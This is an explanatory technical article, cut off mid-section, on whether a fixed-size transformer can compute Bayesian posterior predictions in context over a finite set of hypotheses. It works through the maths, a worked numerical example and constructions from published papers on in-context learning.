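# Can a fixed-size transformer make Bayesian predictions in context over a finite set of models?

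## What is Bayesian prediction over a finite set of models, and what is being asked of the transformer?

In-context learning is the adaptation of a trained neural network to a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The input, or prompt, is typically a list of input-output pairs followed by one more input, the query, and the network has to predict the query's output. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) writes the prompt as a sequence $(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{query}})$. The network therefore resembles a learning algorithm, with the example pairs as its training data.

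Much of the theory of in-context learning concerns small transformers (the architecture behind nearly all large language models) trained on artificial tasks where the best possible prediction can be calculated. When each task comes from a known finite list, that prediction is Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor starts with a finite set of candidate models, weights each by how well it fits the examples so far, and averages the models' predictions. This calculation is short, but it is harder to say whether a fixed-size transformer can carry it out on the examples in its prompt, partly because "fixed size" and "carry it out" each have several meanings.

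### The predictor

Take a list of $K$ hypotheses, $h_1, \ldots, h_K$. Each is a complete rule for the outputs: $h_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ given input $x$. The list is the hypothesis class. A prior $\pi_k$ gives each hypothesis a probability before any example arrives, and the $K$ priors add up to one. After $n$ examples, written $D$ for short, the likelihood of $h_k$ is the probability that it gives to the observed outputs. If the examples are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, the likelihood is a product:

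$$L_k = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_k(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the sum of these products over the whole class, so that the results add up to one. The outcome is the posterior:

$$p(h_k \mid D) = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j L_j}$$

The prediction at the query is the posterior predictive, which averages the hypotheses' predictions with the posterior as weights:

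$$p(y \mid x_{\text{query}}, D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(h_k \mid D)\, h_k(y \mid x_{\text{query}})$$

Statisticians also call this the Bayesian model average. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) defines it with an integral over a continuous parameter. With a finite class, the integral becomes a sum of $K$ terms, which a computer can evaluate exactly. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) uses finite classes so that it can compare trained transformers with the exact answer.

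A product over examples is awkward for a network built mostly out of additions and averages. Logarithms get rid of it. Define the score of a hypothesis as its log prior plus its total log-likelihood:

$$s_k = \log \pi_k + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log h_k(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad p(h_k \mid D) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

The expression on the right is the softmax function, which exponentiates every number in a list and then divides each result by their total. The posterior is therefore a softmax of scores, and each new example adds one term to each score. Adding the same constant to all $K$ scores does not change the posterior, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator.

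The same form covers regression. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied a finite list of linear rules with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and equal priors. The log-likelihood of a rule is its summed squared error divided by $-2\sigma^2$, plus a constant that all the rules share, so a rule with smaller errors has a higher log-likelihood. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior-weighted average of the rules' outputs, and they proved that some transformer computes this average.

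### Three hypotheses and four examples

Suppose each input is A or B and each output is 0 or 1. Under $h_1$, the output is 1 with probability 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Under $h_2$, these probabilities are swapped. Under $h_3$, the output is 1 with probability 0.5 for either input. Each model has prior probability 1/3. The context is (A,1), (B,0), (A,0), (A,1), and the query is A.

Under $h_1$ the four observed outputs have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.0729. Under $h_2$ the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0009, and under $h_3$ it is 0.5 to the fourth power, 0.0625. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three, 0.1363, gives posterior probabilities of 0.535, 0.007 and 0.459. The probability of a 1 at the query is therefore 0.9 × 0.535 + 0.1 × 0.007 + 0.5 × 0.459, or 0.711 when rounded only at the end.

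The score form gives the same numbers one example at a time:

| After example | Total log-likelihood of h1, h2, h3 | Posterior of h1, h2, h3 | Probability of 1 at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.500 |
| (A,1) | −0.105, −2.303, −0.693 | 0.600, 0.067, 0.333 | 0.713 |
| (B,0) | −0.211, −4.605, −1.386 | 0.757, 0.009, 0.234 | 0.799 |
| (A,0) | −2.513, −4.711, −2.079 | 0.377, 0.042, 0.581 | 0.634 |
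| (A,1) | −2.619, −7.013, −2.773 | 0.535, 0.007, 0.459 | 0.711 |

The third example is unlikely under $h_1$, whose total drops by 2.3, and the fair coin becomes the most probable hypothesis until the fourth example reverses the order. At the end, a predictor that used only the most probable hypothesis would answer 0.9, and one that only counted what had followed A would answer two thirds. The Bayesian answer differs from both. It depends on the example with B even though the query is A, because that example is also evidence about which hypothesis is true. Without (B,0), the prediction would be 0.634.

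Hypotheses with little posterior weight can still affect the prediction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example with two hypotheses, weighted 0.95 and 0.05. The first gives a particular next token probability 0, and the second gives it 0.8. The weighted average is 0.04, which comes entirely from the less likely hypothesis. Dropping that hypothesis would reduce the token's predicted probability to 0.

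### What a finite class buys

When the examples are independent, the predictor only has to store the $K$ running totals in the table. It can discard the examples themselves, so the number of totals it stores doesn't grow with the number of examples. A summary that determines the posterior predictive, as these totals do, is called a sufficient statistic.

Only differences between scores matter, so $K-1$ numbers are always enough. In the example above, it is enough to know the number of examples $n$ and the number $m$ that fit the pattern "A with 1, B with 0". The three likelihoods are then $0.9^m\,0.1^{n-m}$, $0.1^m\,0.9^{n-m}$ and $0.5^n$. Chedid works out a case with two hypotheses about a string of As and Bs, one giving A a probability of 0.8 and the other giving B a probability of 0.8. The prediction depends only on the count of As minus the count of Bs. After AAB, or any other string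 where this difference is 1, the probability of another A is 0.68.

A few numbers can sometimes summarize the data for an infinite class too. For Gaussian data with an unknown mean and a Gaussian prior, the posterior in Sosa and colleagues depends on the data only through the sample mean and the number of observations. That relies on the algebraic form of the Gaussian likelihood, whereas the $K$ totals are enough for a finite class whatever form its hypotheses take. A finite class also limits the total extra log loss from not knowing which hypothesis is true, to at most $\log K$ if the prior is uniform.

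The predictor can keep only its totals because the outputs are independent. If outputs depended on earlier outputs, the log-likelihood would still be a sum with one term per example, but each new term would also depend on the history. The predictor would then have to keep its totals and whatever part of the history later terms depend on.

### When the truth is not on the list

So far we have assumed that one of the $K$ hypotheses produced the data. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, and writes that a perfect match almost never occurs in practice. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior when none of the $K$ hypotheses matches, because it can only divide probability among them.

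The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a hypothesis is the average extra log loss from predicting with it when the data come from the true process. Sosa and colleagues state that, in a finite class, the posterior probability of the hypothesis with the smallest divergence goes to one as examples accumulate. They assume that the divergences are finite, that one hypothesis is strictly closest and that every hypothesis has nonzero prior probability. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) contains a proof of the corresponding result for much larger classes.

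The closest model in this sense can fail to reflect which outcome is more likely. Suppose that in the example the true probability of a 1 is 0.7 at A and 0.3 at B. Both $h_1$ and $h_3$ are then off by 0.2 on each input, but the divergence is 0.154 for $h_1$ and 0.082 for $h_3$, because $h_1$ incurs a large loss whenever an outcome it gave probability 0.1 occurs. With enough examples the posterior settles on $h_3$, the fair coin, and the prediction at A goes to 0.5 even though 1 is more likely there.

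Müller and colleagues show the same effect with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6. On average, the prediction is close to the true value of 0.5 after a few tosses, then drifts towards 0.6 as the data grow. One head and one tail together multiply the odds in favour of 0.6 by (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.3 × 0.7), about 1.14. Starting from even odds, a hundred tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails bring the odds to roughly 790 to 1. A mixture with odds of two to one in favour of 0.6 would predict exactly 0.5. Along a balanced sequence, the posterior reaches that mixture after about ten tosses but does not stay there, because each further pair of one head and one tail still favours 0.6.

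More data therefore does not help when the likelihood is wrong. Jewson contrasts this with a wrong prior, whose influence fades as data accumulates. One remedy in his review raises the likelihood to a power $w$ below one before applying Bayes' rule, so $w$ multiplies the total log-likelihood in the score. The posterior then concentrates more slowly, but for a fixed $w$ it still concentrates on the same hypothesis.

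The transformer's target is the exact posterior predictive of the given class, even when that prediction is wrong. A network that kept predicting 0.5 for Müller's coin would forecast better, but it would not be doing Bayesian prediction over those two hypotheses.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words; in the artificial tasks, a token usually holds an input, an output or a pair of the two. An embedding turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, which usually also includes information about the token's position. Every later layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which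 layers communicate. The stream holds what earlier layers have put there, in a fixed number of dimensions, and does no processing itself.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. From each position's vector, three learned matrices compute a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (This query vector is unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt.) The output at position $i$ is

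$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_{\text{key}}})}$$

where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors. The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. In language models a mask limits the sums to position $i$ and the positions before it. Most layers run several such operations, called heads, side by side. If all the scores in a head are equal, each of $n$ positions gets weight $1/n$ and the head returns the plain mean of the values. This is pooling. The posterior depends on a sum over examples, and pooling returns that sum divided by $n$, a mismatch that any Bayesian construction has to deal with.

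The feed-forward layer acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, applies a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0, z)$ to every entry, and then multiplies and adds again. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned rescaling. The original design normalised after each attention or feed-forward step, but the current standard is to normalise before it (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025, *The Transformer Cookbook*). Normalisation removes the overall size of a vector, which is a problem when that size represents the amount of evidence, and some theoretical constructions leave it out. After the last layer, a final linear map and usually a softmax turn the vector at the last position into a prediction.

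Attention and the posterior predictive are both averages with softmax weights, but Chedid warns against equating them without further assumptions. Attention weights range over positions in the prompt, whereas posterior weights range over hypotheses. Nothing in the architecture makes a score between two positions equal to a log prior plus a total log-likelihood, so whether a transformer computes a posterior depends on its parameters.

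### Fixed in what respect?

The plainest reading of "fixed-size" is that one network, with one set of weights, handles every context length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, stress that context length is not a parameter of a transformer. The same weights apply to a prompt of any length, much as a finite automaton can process a string of any length. Real systems do cap the length, for example at 256,000 tokens. Some theoretical results are less strict. Yang and colleagues allow position embeddings and numerical precision to depend on the length. They also allow the weights to depend on a maximum length, provided one states how the size grows. Under a theorem of that last kind, the network for a thousand examples may differ from the one for ten thousand.

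It is more reasonable to ask for one network per class, with a width that may depend on the class size $K$ but not on $n$, than for a single network that works for every $K$. The weights have to encode the hypotheses, so a new class needs new weights, and in the obvious layout the residual stream needs room for $K$ totals.

Computers store each number in a limited number of bits, while many proofs use exact real numbers. If attention spreads evenly over $n$ examples, each weight is $1/n$, which rounds to zero for large enough $n$ if the number of bits is constant. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) credits this argument to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. Because of it, theorists commonly allow the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of $n$. A network with fixed weights can therefore still need more bits per number as the prompt gets longer. Whether such a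 network counts as fixed-size depends partly on the definition, but a construction that works at every prompt length in exact arithmetic can fail with sixteen-bit numbers.

### Representing, learning and computing

The word "can" in the question is also ambiguous. It may mean only that suitable weights exist, which a mathematician can prove by writing them down, or it may mean that training finds such weights. It may also mean that a trained network whose predictions are Bayesian computes them by Bayesian steps, with something inside it that corresponds to scores and a posterior.

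Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied these separately for linear regression. They first constructed transformers that carry out steps of known regression algorithms, and described the result as a bound on the size that suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each one. They then trained transformers and measured the average squared difference between the networks' predictions and those of the textbook methods. Finally, they decoded intermediate quantities of those methods, such as the regression weights, from the networks' later layers. They called this last evidence preliminary.

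The example with A and B shows why matching predictions cannot establish how a network works. One network might keep three running totals and apply a softmax. Another might keep the counts $n$ and $m$ and evaluate a formula. A third might have memorised the answer to every prompt of up to ten examples. All three give identical outputs on those prompts. Longer prompts would distinguish the memorising network from the other two, but telling those two apart requires examining or altering their internal quantities.

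A transformer's behaviour can match exact Bayesian prediction more or less closely. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers with exact posterior predictives both on their loss and on how their predictions respond to deliberate changes in the data source, since a single match in average loss is weak support for a Bayesian account. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them, and a failed training run does not refute the proof, because gradient descent may have missed those weights. But training cannot find weights that don't exist, so it makes sense to start with the construction.

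## How can attention and feed-forward layers be arranged to compute the prediction?

The formulas for the score and the posterior largely determine the order of the calculation. The network first joins each input to its output, then a feed-forward layer computes $K$ log-likelihoods at each example. Attention gathers these at the query, where the network adds the log priors, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get $K$ weights. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding model's prediction at the query and sums the products.

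Attention has to do the steps that involve several positions, and feed-forward layers suit the steps that apply a nonlinear function within one position. Either component could do the normalisation, and the choice affects the layout of the prompt.

### From the prompt to the scores

In the example with inputs A and B, outputs 0 and 1, and three hypotheses, if inputs and outputs are separate tokens, the prompt reads A, 1, B, 0, A, 0, A, 1, followed by the query A. A log-likelihood depends on both an input and its output, but the vector at the first "1" initially contains no information about the A before it. An attention head has to copy that information to the "1" position.

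Akyürek and colleagues give weights for such a head. Position $i$ has the key vector $e_i$, with a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the query vector $Ne_{i-1}$, where $N$ is a large number. The dot product is $N$ for the preceding position and 0 for all the others, so the softmax puts almost all the attention on the preceding position. These keys need one coordinate per position, so a network of fixed width needs a more compact way to encode positions. The network can skip this step when each token already holds a whole input-output pair.

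When one vector contains both $x$ and $y$ for an example, a feed-forward layer can work as a lookup table. The coordinate $[x = \text{A}]$ is 1 if the input is A and 0 otherwise. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0, [x = \text{A}] + [y = 1] - 1)$ is 1 for the pair (A,1) and 0 for the other three pairs, so four such units cover every case. The layer's second matrix then maps the active unit to the pair's log-likelihoods under the three hypotheses, which for (A,1) are log 0.9, log 0.1 and log 0.5. The entries of this matrix encode the hypotheses. At every input token, further units write the hypotheses' predictions for that input (0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for A) in separate coordinates, so that they are available at the query.

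A finite table can't cover continuous inputs, so for these the layer has to compute or approximate the log-likelihood as a function. A hypothesis that assigns probability 0 to some outcome is also a problem, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The layer can only write a large negative number instead, so if that outcome occurs, the hypothesis becomes very improbable but is not ruled out.

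An attention head at the query then averages the log-likelihoods from the output tokens, weighting each token equally. The network must take logarithms before this step and exponentials after it, because Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's probabilities. If the feed-forward layer wrote plain probabilities, attention would average them instead. In the example, these averages are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, which lead to a prediction of 0.607. Adding more examples in the same proportions would never sharpen the weights on the hypotheses. Attention returns the mean log-likelihood rather than the total, but we assume for now that the network has the exact total.

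The log priors are $K$ constants, so a feed-forward layer can add them using its constant vector. All $K$ scores are now coordinates of a single vector at the query.

### The theorem for mixtures of linear regressions

Pathak and colleagues carry out the whole construction for their list of linear rules with equal priors and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each rule is a vector $w_k$ of $d$ numbers, which predicts the inner product $\langle w_k, x \rangle$, so the posterior-weighted average of the predictions is

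$$\hat{y} = \langle \hat{w}, x_{\text{query}} \rangle, \qquad \hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\langle w_k, x_i \rangle - y_i)^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\langle w_j, x_i \rangle - y_i)^2\right)}$$

The vector $\hat{w}$ is the posterior mean of the weights. It depends only on the examples, and the query is used only in the final inner product. The transformer in the theorem is autoregressive, so no position attends to later ones.

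The proof treats the residual stream as a matrix with one column per token, or $2n+1$ columns in all, and fills in its rows with nine operations:

| | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy down | Each input column gets a second copy of its input, lower in the column |
| 2 | Copy over | Each output column gets the input from the column before it |
| 3 | Copy down | The output gets a row of its own |
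| 4 | Linear map | Output columns get $K$ residuals $\langle w_k, x_i \rangle - y_i$; the query column gets $K$ predictions $\langle w_k, x_{\text{query}} \rangle$ |
| 5 | Multiply | Output columns get the $K$ squared residuals |
| 6 | Scaled sum | The query column gets the $K$ sums of squares, times $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ |
| 7 | Softmax | The query column gets the $K$ posterior probabilities |
| 8 | Multiply | The query column gets each probability times the matching prediction |
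| 9 | Linear map | The query column gets the sum of these products, $\hat{y}$ |

The fourth operation uses one set of weights to compute both the residuals and the query's prediction. It subtracts each column's output from its prediction, and because the query column has a zero in place of the output, the result there is the prediction itself.

The matrix has $2d + 4K + 2$ rows (Pathak and colleagues write $m$ for $K$). The first $d$ rows hold the token, the next $d$ hold the copied input, and one row after that holds the output. Residuals, squares, probabilities and products take $K$ rows each, and the last row holds the answer. The rows that hold squares at the examples hold the totals at the query. For 20-dimensional inputs and 20 hypotheses, the matrix has 122 rows at any context length.

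Most of the nine operations are cases of a building block from Akyürek and colleagues. An attention head averages chosen coordinates over chosen positions, and the feed-forward layer adds the result to coordinates at the current position, or multiplies the two, and writes the answer elsewhere. Multiplication is the difficult case, because a feed-forward layer only forms weighted sums and applies a fixed function to each. Their solution uses GeLU, a smooth variant of $\max(0, z)$:

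$$ab \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \left( \text{GeLU}(a+b) - \text{GeLU}(a) - \text{GeLU}(b) \right)$$

Near zero, GeLU is approximately a linear term plus a quadratic term. The subtraction cancels the linear term and leaves the quadratic's cross term, which is proportional to $ab$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, the GeLU formula gives 0.00988, while the true product is 0.01. Dividing both inputs by ten first and scaling the result back up cuts the relative error by a factor of about a hundred. In exact arithmetic, the transformer can therefore match the prediction formula as closely as desired, although the theorem's wording suggests an exact match.

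The full network is larger than the list of operations suggests. Akyürek and colleagues' building block needs about four scratch coordinates for every number it processes, so the total width exceeds $2d + 4K + 2$. The softmax takes several layers, so the nine operations do not correspond to nine layers. Pathak and colleagues' derivation of the sixth operation from the same building block also has a gap. The block returns an average, so their scaled sum is too small by a factor of $n$ unless the network restores that factor.

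### Two ways to normalise

Attention computes a softmax over positions, but the $K$ scores are coordinates of one vector at one position. The network must therefore either compute a second softmax over that vector's coordinates or spread the hypotheses over several positions.

Within the vector, a feed-forward layer can approximate the exponential of each score over a limited range, and a linear map can add the results. The remaining step is division. Akyürek and colleagues do this with layer normalisation, which divides a vector's entries by their standard deviation. To compute $a/c$, with $c$ positive, the network fills a vector with a large multiple of $c$, a small multiple of $a$, a third entry that brings the mean to zero, and zeros elsewhere. This vector's standard deviation is almost exactly proportional to $c$, so normalisation turns the second entry into $a/c$ times a known constant,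 which the next matrix removes.

Pathak and colleagues use this division and obtain the exponentials from attention. They place two auxiliary keys, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in the earlier columns. A query vector $(s, 0)$ has dot products $s$ and 0 with them, so the total attention on the first key is $e^s/(e^s + 1)$. (Their proof has 1 as the query's second entry, but the formula needs 0.) Setting $s = -s_k$ gives $1/(1 + e^{s_k})$. They invert this fraction with one division, subtract 1 to get $e^{s_k}$, and divide by the sum of the exponentials to get the posterior. The method needs either one head per hypothesis or several layers in turn. It also needs exact arithmetic, because adding 1 to a very small exponential and then subtracting 1 can leave zero.

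The alternative is to give each hypothesis a position. Add $K$ tokens to the prompt after the query's input, and one more position at the end for the answer. Each of the $K$ tokens gathers the score of its own hypothesis from the examples and uses that score as its key. If the last position has a constant query vector, scaled to cancel the $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ in the attention formula, then its attention weight on token $k$ is

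$$\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

which is the posterior probability of $h_k$. When the value at token $k$ is that hypothesis's prediction for the query, the head's output is the posterior-weighted average. A single head thus exponentiates, normalises, multiplies and sums, and the network needs no separate division.

These tokens hold scores, so they must be able to attend to the examples. In an autoregressive transformer, tokens placed before the context can't, so their scores would stay at the log priors. The tokens must come after the context unless the network uses bidirectional attention, where every position can attend to every other. An autoregressive network that predicts after each example, as in most training, would then need $K$ new tokens for each prediction.

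One way around this, suggested by Pathak and colleagues' auxiliary keys, is to put $K$ label tokens at the start of the prompt, with fixed keys $e_1, \ldots, e_K$, and keep the scores at the query position as before. If the query vector is the list of scores $(s_1, \ldots, s_K)$, again suitably scaled, its dot product with $e_k$ is $s_k$. The attention weights are the same as in the previous layout, but the label tokens never need to attend to an example, and one set serves every later position. For linear regression, the value at label $k$ can be $w_k$, so the head returns $\hat{w}$. The disadvantage is that the keys need at least $K$ coordinates, whereas a token that holds its own score needs only one coordinate for it.

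In either layout, the head should put no weight on any other position. An extra coordinate in the keys can give those positions a large negative dot product, but softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a little of their content still enters the head's output. When outcomes are discrete, the hypotheses' scores also become more negative with each example, so the network has to keep the dot products of the unwanted positions below those scores, for instance by first subtracting one hypothesis's score from all $K$.

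### The example, layer by layer

The example needs three layers if three label tokens are placed at the start and the exact totals are supplied. The first layer's attention joins inputs to outputs, and its feed-forward part looks up the log-likelihoods. The second layer's attention gathers the totals at the query, and its feed-forward part adds the log prior, log 1/3 or −1.099, to each. The third layer's attention reads the label tokens and returns the posterior, and its feed-forward part combines the posterior with the predictions.

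| Quantity | Where | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of (A,1) | first example | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.693 |
| Log-likelihood of (B,0) | second example | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.693 |
| Log-likelihood of (A,0) | third example | −2.303 | −0.105 | −0.693 |
| Log-likelihood of (A,1) | fourth example | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.693 |
| Total, supplied exactly | query | −2.619 | −7.013 | −2.773 |
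| Score, with log prior | query | −3.717 | −8.112 | −3.871 |
| Posterior | query | 0.535 | 0.007 | 0.459 |
| Prediction of 1 at A | query | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product | query | 0.481 | 0.001 | 0.229 |

The products add up to 0.711, which is the Bayesian prediction. The attention softmax computes the exponentials of the scores (0.0243, 0.0003 and 0.0208) internally, so no coordinate stores them.

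The last multiplication doesn't need the GeLU approximation when the set of inputs is finite. Let $p_k$ be the posterior probability of $h_k$. A hidden unit that computes $\max(0, p_k + [x_{\text{query}} = \text{A}] - 1)$ returns $p_k$ if the query is A and 0 if it is B, because $p_k$ is never more than 1. Six such units, one for each pair of hypothesis and input, can add up the products exactly if their output weights are the probabilities that the hypotheses predict. With exact totals, the only errors in this network come from attention that leaks to unwanted positions.

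### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

At this point one coordinate holds 0.711. A network that outputs a plain number, like Pathak and colleagues' regression networks, can report this value directly and needs no further step. A language model, however, ends in a softmax over possible outputs. To report 0.711, it has to give the softmax the logarithms of 0.711 and 0.289, or any two numbers with the same difference, 0.902. It therefore has to average first and take logarithms afterwards.

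It is easy to get this the wrong way round. Log-probabilities are what the final softmax takes as input, and the network has already computed log-likelihoods for the examples. A designer might therefore have each hypothesis write its log-probabilities for the query, average these with the posterior weights, and pass the result to the softmax. This gives

$$q(y) = \frac{\prod_{k} h_k(y \mid x_{\text{query}})^{p_k}}{\sum_{y'} \prod_{k} h_k(y' \mid x_{\text{query}})^{p_k}}$$

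which is a geometric mixture. The posterior predictive is an arithmetic mixture, a weighted average of the probabilities themselves. In the example, the log-odds of a 1 at A are 2.197 under $h_1$, −2.197 under $h_2$ and 0 under $h_3$. Their posterior-weighted average is 1.161, so the softmax returns 0.761. The posterior is correct to the last digit in this network and the prediction is still wrong.

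If the posterior predictive is the correct distribution for the query's outcome, predicting 0.761 adds about 0.007 nats to the average log loss (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). The two mixtures agree when one hypothesis has nearly all the posterior weight, or when every hypothesis with noticeable weight makes the same prediction at the query. The mistake would therefore be hard to detect on long prompts, where the posterior has usually settled.

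The geometric mixture is much less accurate in other cases. In the earlier example, a token's whole probability of 0.04 came from the less likely of two hypotheses. The geometric mixture gives that token probability 0, as it does any outcome that has probability 0 under a hypothesis with positive weight. For a continuous output, suppose that two equally weighted hypotheses predict Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −2 and 2. The posterior predictive has two peaks, but the geometric mixture is a single Gaussian centred at 0, where neither hypothesis has much probability. Both mixtures have mean 0, so comparing mean predictions, as in the regression theorem, wouldn't reveal the difference.

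One more feed-forward layer solves this by approximating the logarithm of each averaged probability. The posterior predictive probability of an outcome always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the hypotheses give it, here 0.1 and 0.9. The logarithm is smooth and easy to approximate over that range, but it becomes steep and harder to approximate when all the hypotheses give some outcome a probability close to 0.

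Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct a transformer that outputs a whole distribution for Gaussian process regression. The class of functions is infinite, but the posterior predictive is a single Gaussian, so the transformer only has to compute a mean and a variance. Its attention layers use a generalised form of attention, with a kernel function in place of the softmax. They compute the mean and variance with an iterative solver whose error shrinks exponentially in the number of layers. A feed-forward network then converts these two numbers into inputs for a softmax over bins.

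A single Gaussian requires no mixing. For a finite mixture of Gaussian processes, Kang and colleagues suggest that a separate head could handle each component and an additional module could represent the mixture weights, but they leave the full treatment to future work. Such a module would have to average the components' bin probabilities before taking logarithms, because averaging the logarithms would produce the geometric mixture instead.

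### Choosing among learning algorithms

So far the hypotheses have been complete rules already stored in the network's weights. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with $K$ learning algorithms, each of which first fits a predictor to the prompt. For example, the algorithms can be versions of ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, with $K$ different penalty strengths. The network must then choose a strength based on the prompt.

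Their main mechanism resembles validation on a held-out sample. The network divides the context into a training part and a validation part, and early layers run all $K$ algorithms on the training part. Three more layers then choose among the resulting predictors. Attention computes each predictor's mean loss $L_k$ on the validation examples, two feed-forward layers turn these losses into weights, and a last attention layer averages the predictions using these weights. The attention is bidirectional and replaces the softmax with $\max(0, z)$ divided by the number of positions.

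This outline is close to the Bayesian one, but the weights are different. For each predictor the network computes

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \max(0, L_k - L_j), \qquad u_k = \max(0, 1 - c_k/\gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. The best predictor has $c_k = 0$ and $u_k = 1$, and one whose loss exceeds the best by $\gamma$ or more has $u_k = 0$. The network then goes down the list and gives each predictor a weight of $u_k$, or whatever remains of a total of 1 if that is less. The output is therefore an average of predictors that all come within $\gamma$ of the lowest validation loss.

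The three hypotheses from the example show how far these weights can be from a posterior. The hypotheses need no fitting, so all four examples can be used for validation. With log loss, their mean losses are 0.655, 1.753 and 0.693. For $\gamma = 0.1$, the values of $u_k$ are 1, 0 and 0.615. If the order is $h_1, h_2, h_3$, then $h_1$ has weight 1 and the prediction is 0.9. If $h_3$ is first instead, it has weight 0.615, $h_1$ has the remaining 0.385, and the prediction is 0.654. Both predictions differ from the Bayesian prediction of 0.711, and the weights depend on the order of the list, which a posterior would not.

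The rule compares mean losses with a fixed tolerance, so it doesn't need the total loss that the posterior depends on, and its selection weights don't depend on the amount of data. After four examples, the posterior odds of $h_1$ against $h_3$ are 1.17 to 1. If the same four examples appeared a hundred times, the odds would be about 4.8 million to 1, but the selection weights would be the same.

Bai and colleagues nevertheless prove a result about Bayes optimality for linear regression with an unknown noise level. All the examples in a prompt share one noise level, drawn at random from $K$ values $\sigma_k$, and one weight vector, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If the noise level were known, the best prediction would come from ridge regression with penalty $d\sigma_k^2/n$. Since it is unknown, the best prediction is an average of the $K$ ridge predictions, weighted by the posterior probabilities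 of the noise levels.

Those weights are harder to compute than the ones in the earlier construction. The examples share an unknown weight vector, so they are not independent given the noise level alone, and the likelihood of a noise level does not factor into one term per example. Bai and colleagues derive a closed form for this likelihood, which contains the determinant of a $d \times d$ matrix built from all the inputs. A network that implemented the Bayesian formula directly would have to approximate that determinant for each of the $K$ levels.

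Their network avoids this by using the validation mechanism. It has on the order of $\log n$ layers and $K$ heads per layer, for fixed noise levels. For large $n$ and $d$, its expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log K}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

up to logarithmic factors in the formal version. The exponent comes from a compromise over the size of the validation part, $n_{\text{val}}$. Holding examples back from training costs about $n_{\text{val}}/n$, and judging the predictors on few examples costs about $\sqrt{\log K / n_{\text{val}}}$. The two are equal when $n_{\text{val}}$ is about $n^{2/3} (\log K)^{1/3}$, which gives the bound. Halving it takes eight times as many examples, whereas the exact Bayesian predictor holds nothing back.

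For squared error, the excess over the lowest possible expected error is the average squared distance from the Bayesian prediction. The theorem therefore shows that the network's predictions approach the Bayesian ones as the context grows, even though no quantity in the network equals the posterior over noise levels. It doesn't show that the two predictions are close on short prompts, because the bound has an unspecified constant and shrinks slowly.

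The proof establishes the stronger result that, on each noise level, the network approaches the error of a predictor that knows the level in advance. Not knowing the level therefore adds very little error in a long context, so choosing one good ridge predictor does about as well as averaging all of them. Averaging matters when the data leave several hypotheses plausible, as in the four-example prompt where the answers were 0.9 and 0.711. The guarantee also applies to a different network at each scale of context length, because the number of layers grows with $\log n$. The Bayesian construction for a fixed class uses the same number of layers at every length, provided that it can recover the total.

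## How does a network that averages its context recover the total evidence?

The construction so far took each model's total log-likelihood as given, but pooling returns only the mean over examples. Yang and colleagues build a pooling head by setting its query and key matrices to zero. If the network uses the mean in place of the total, it doesn't account for the number of examples in the context.

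### What the mean gets wrong

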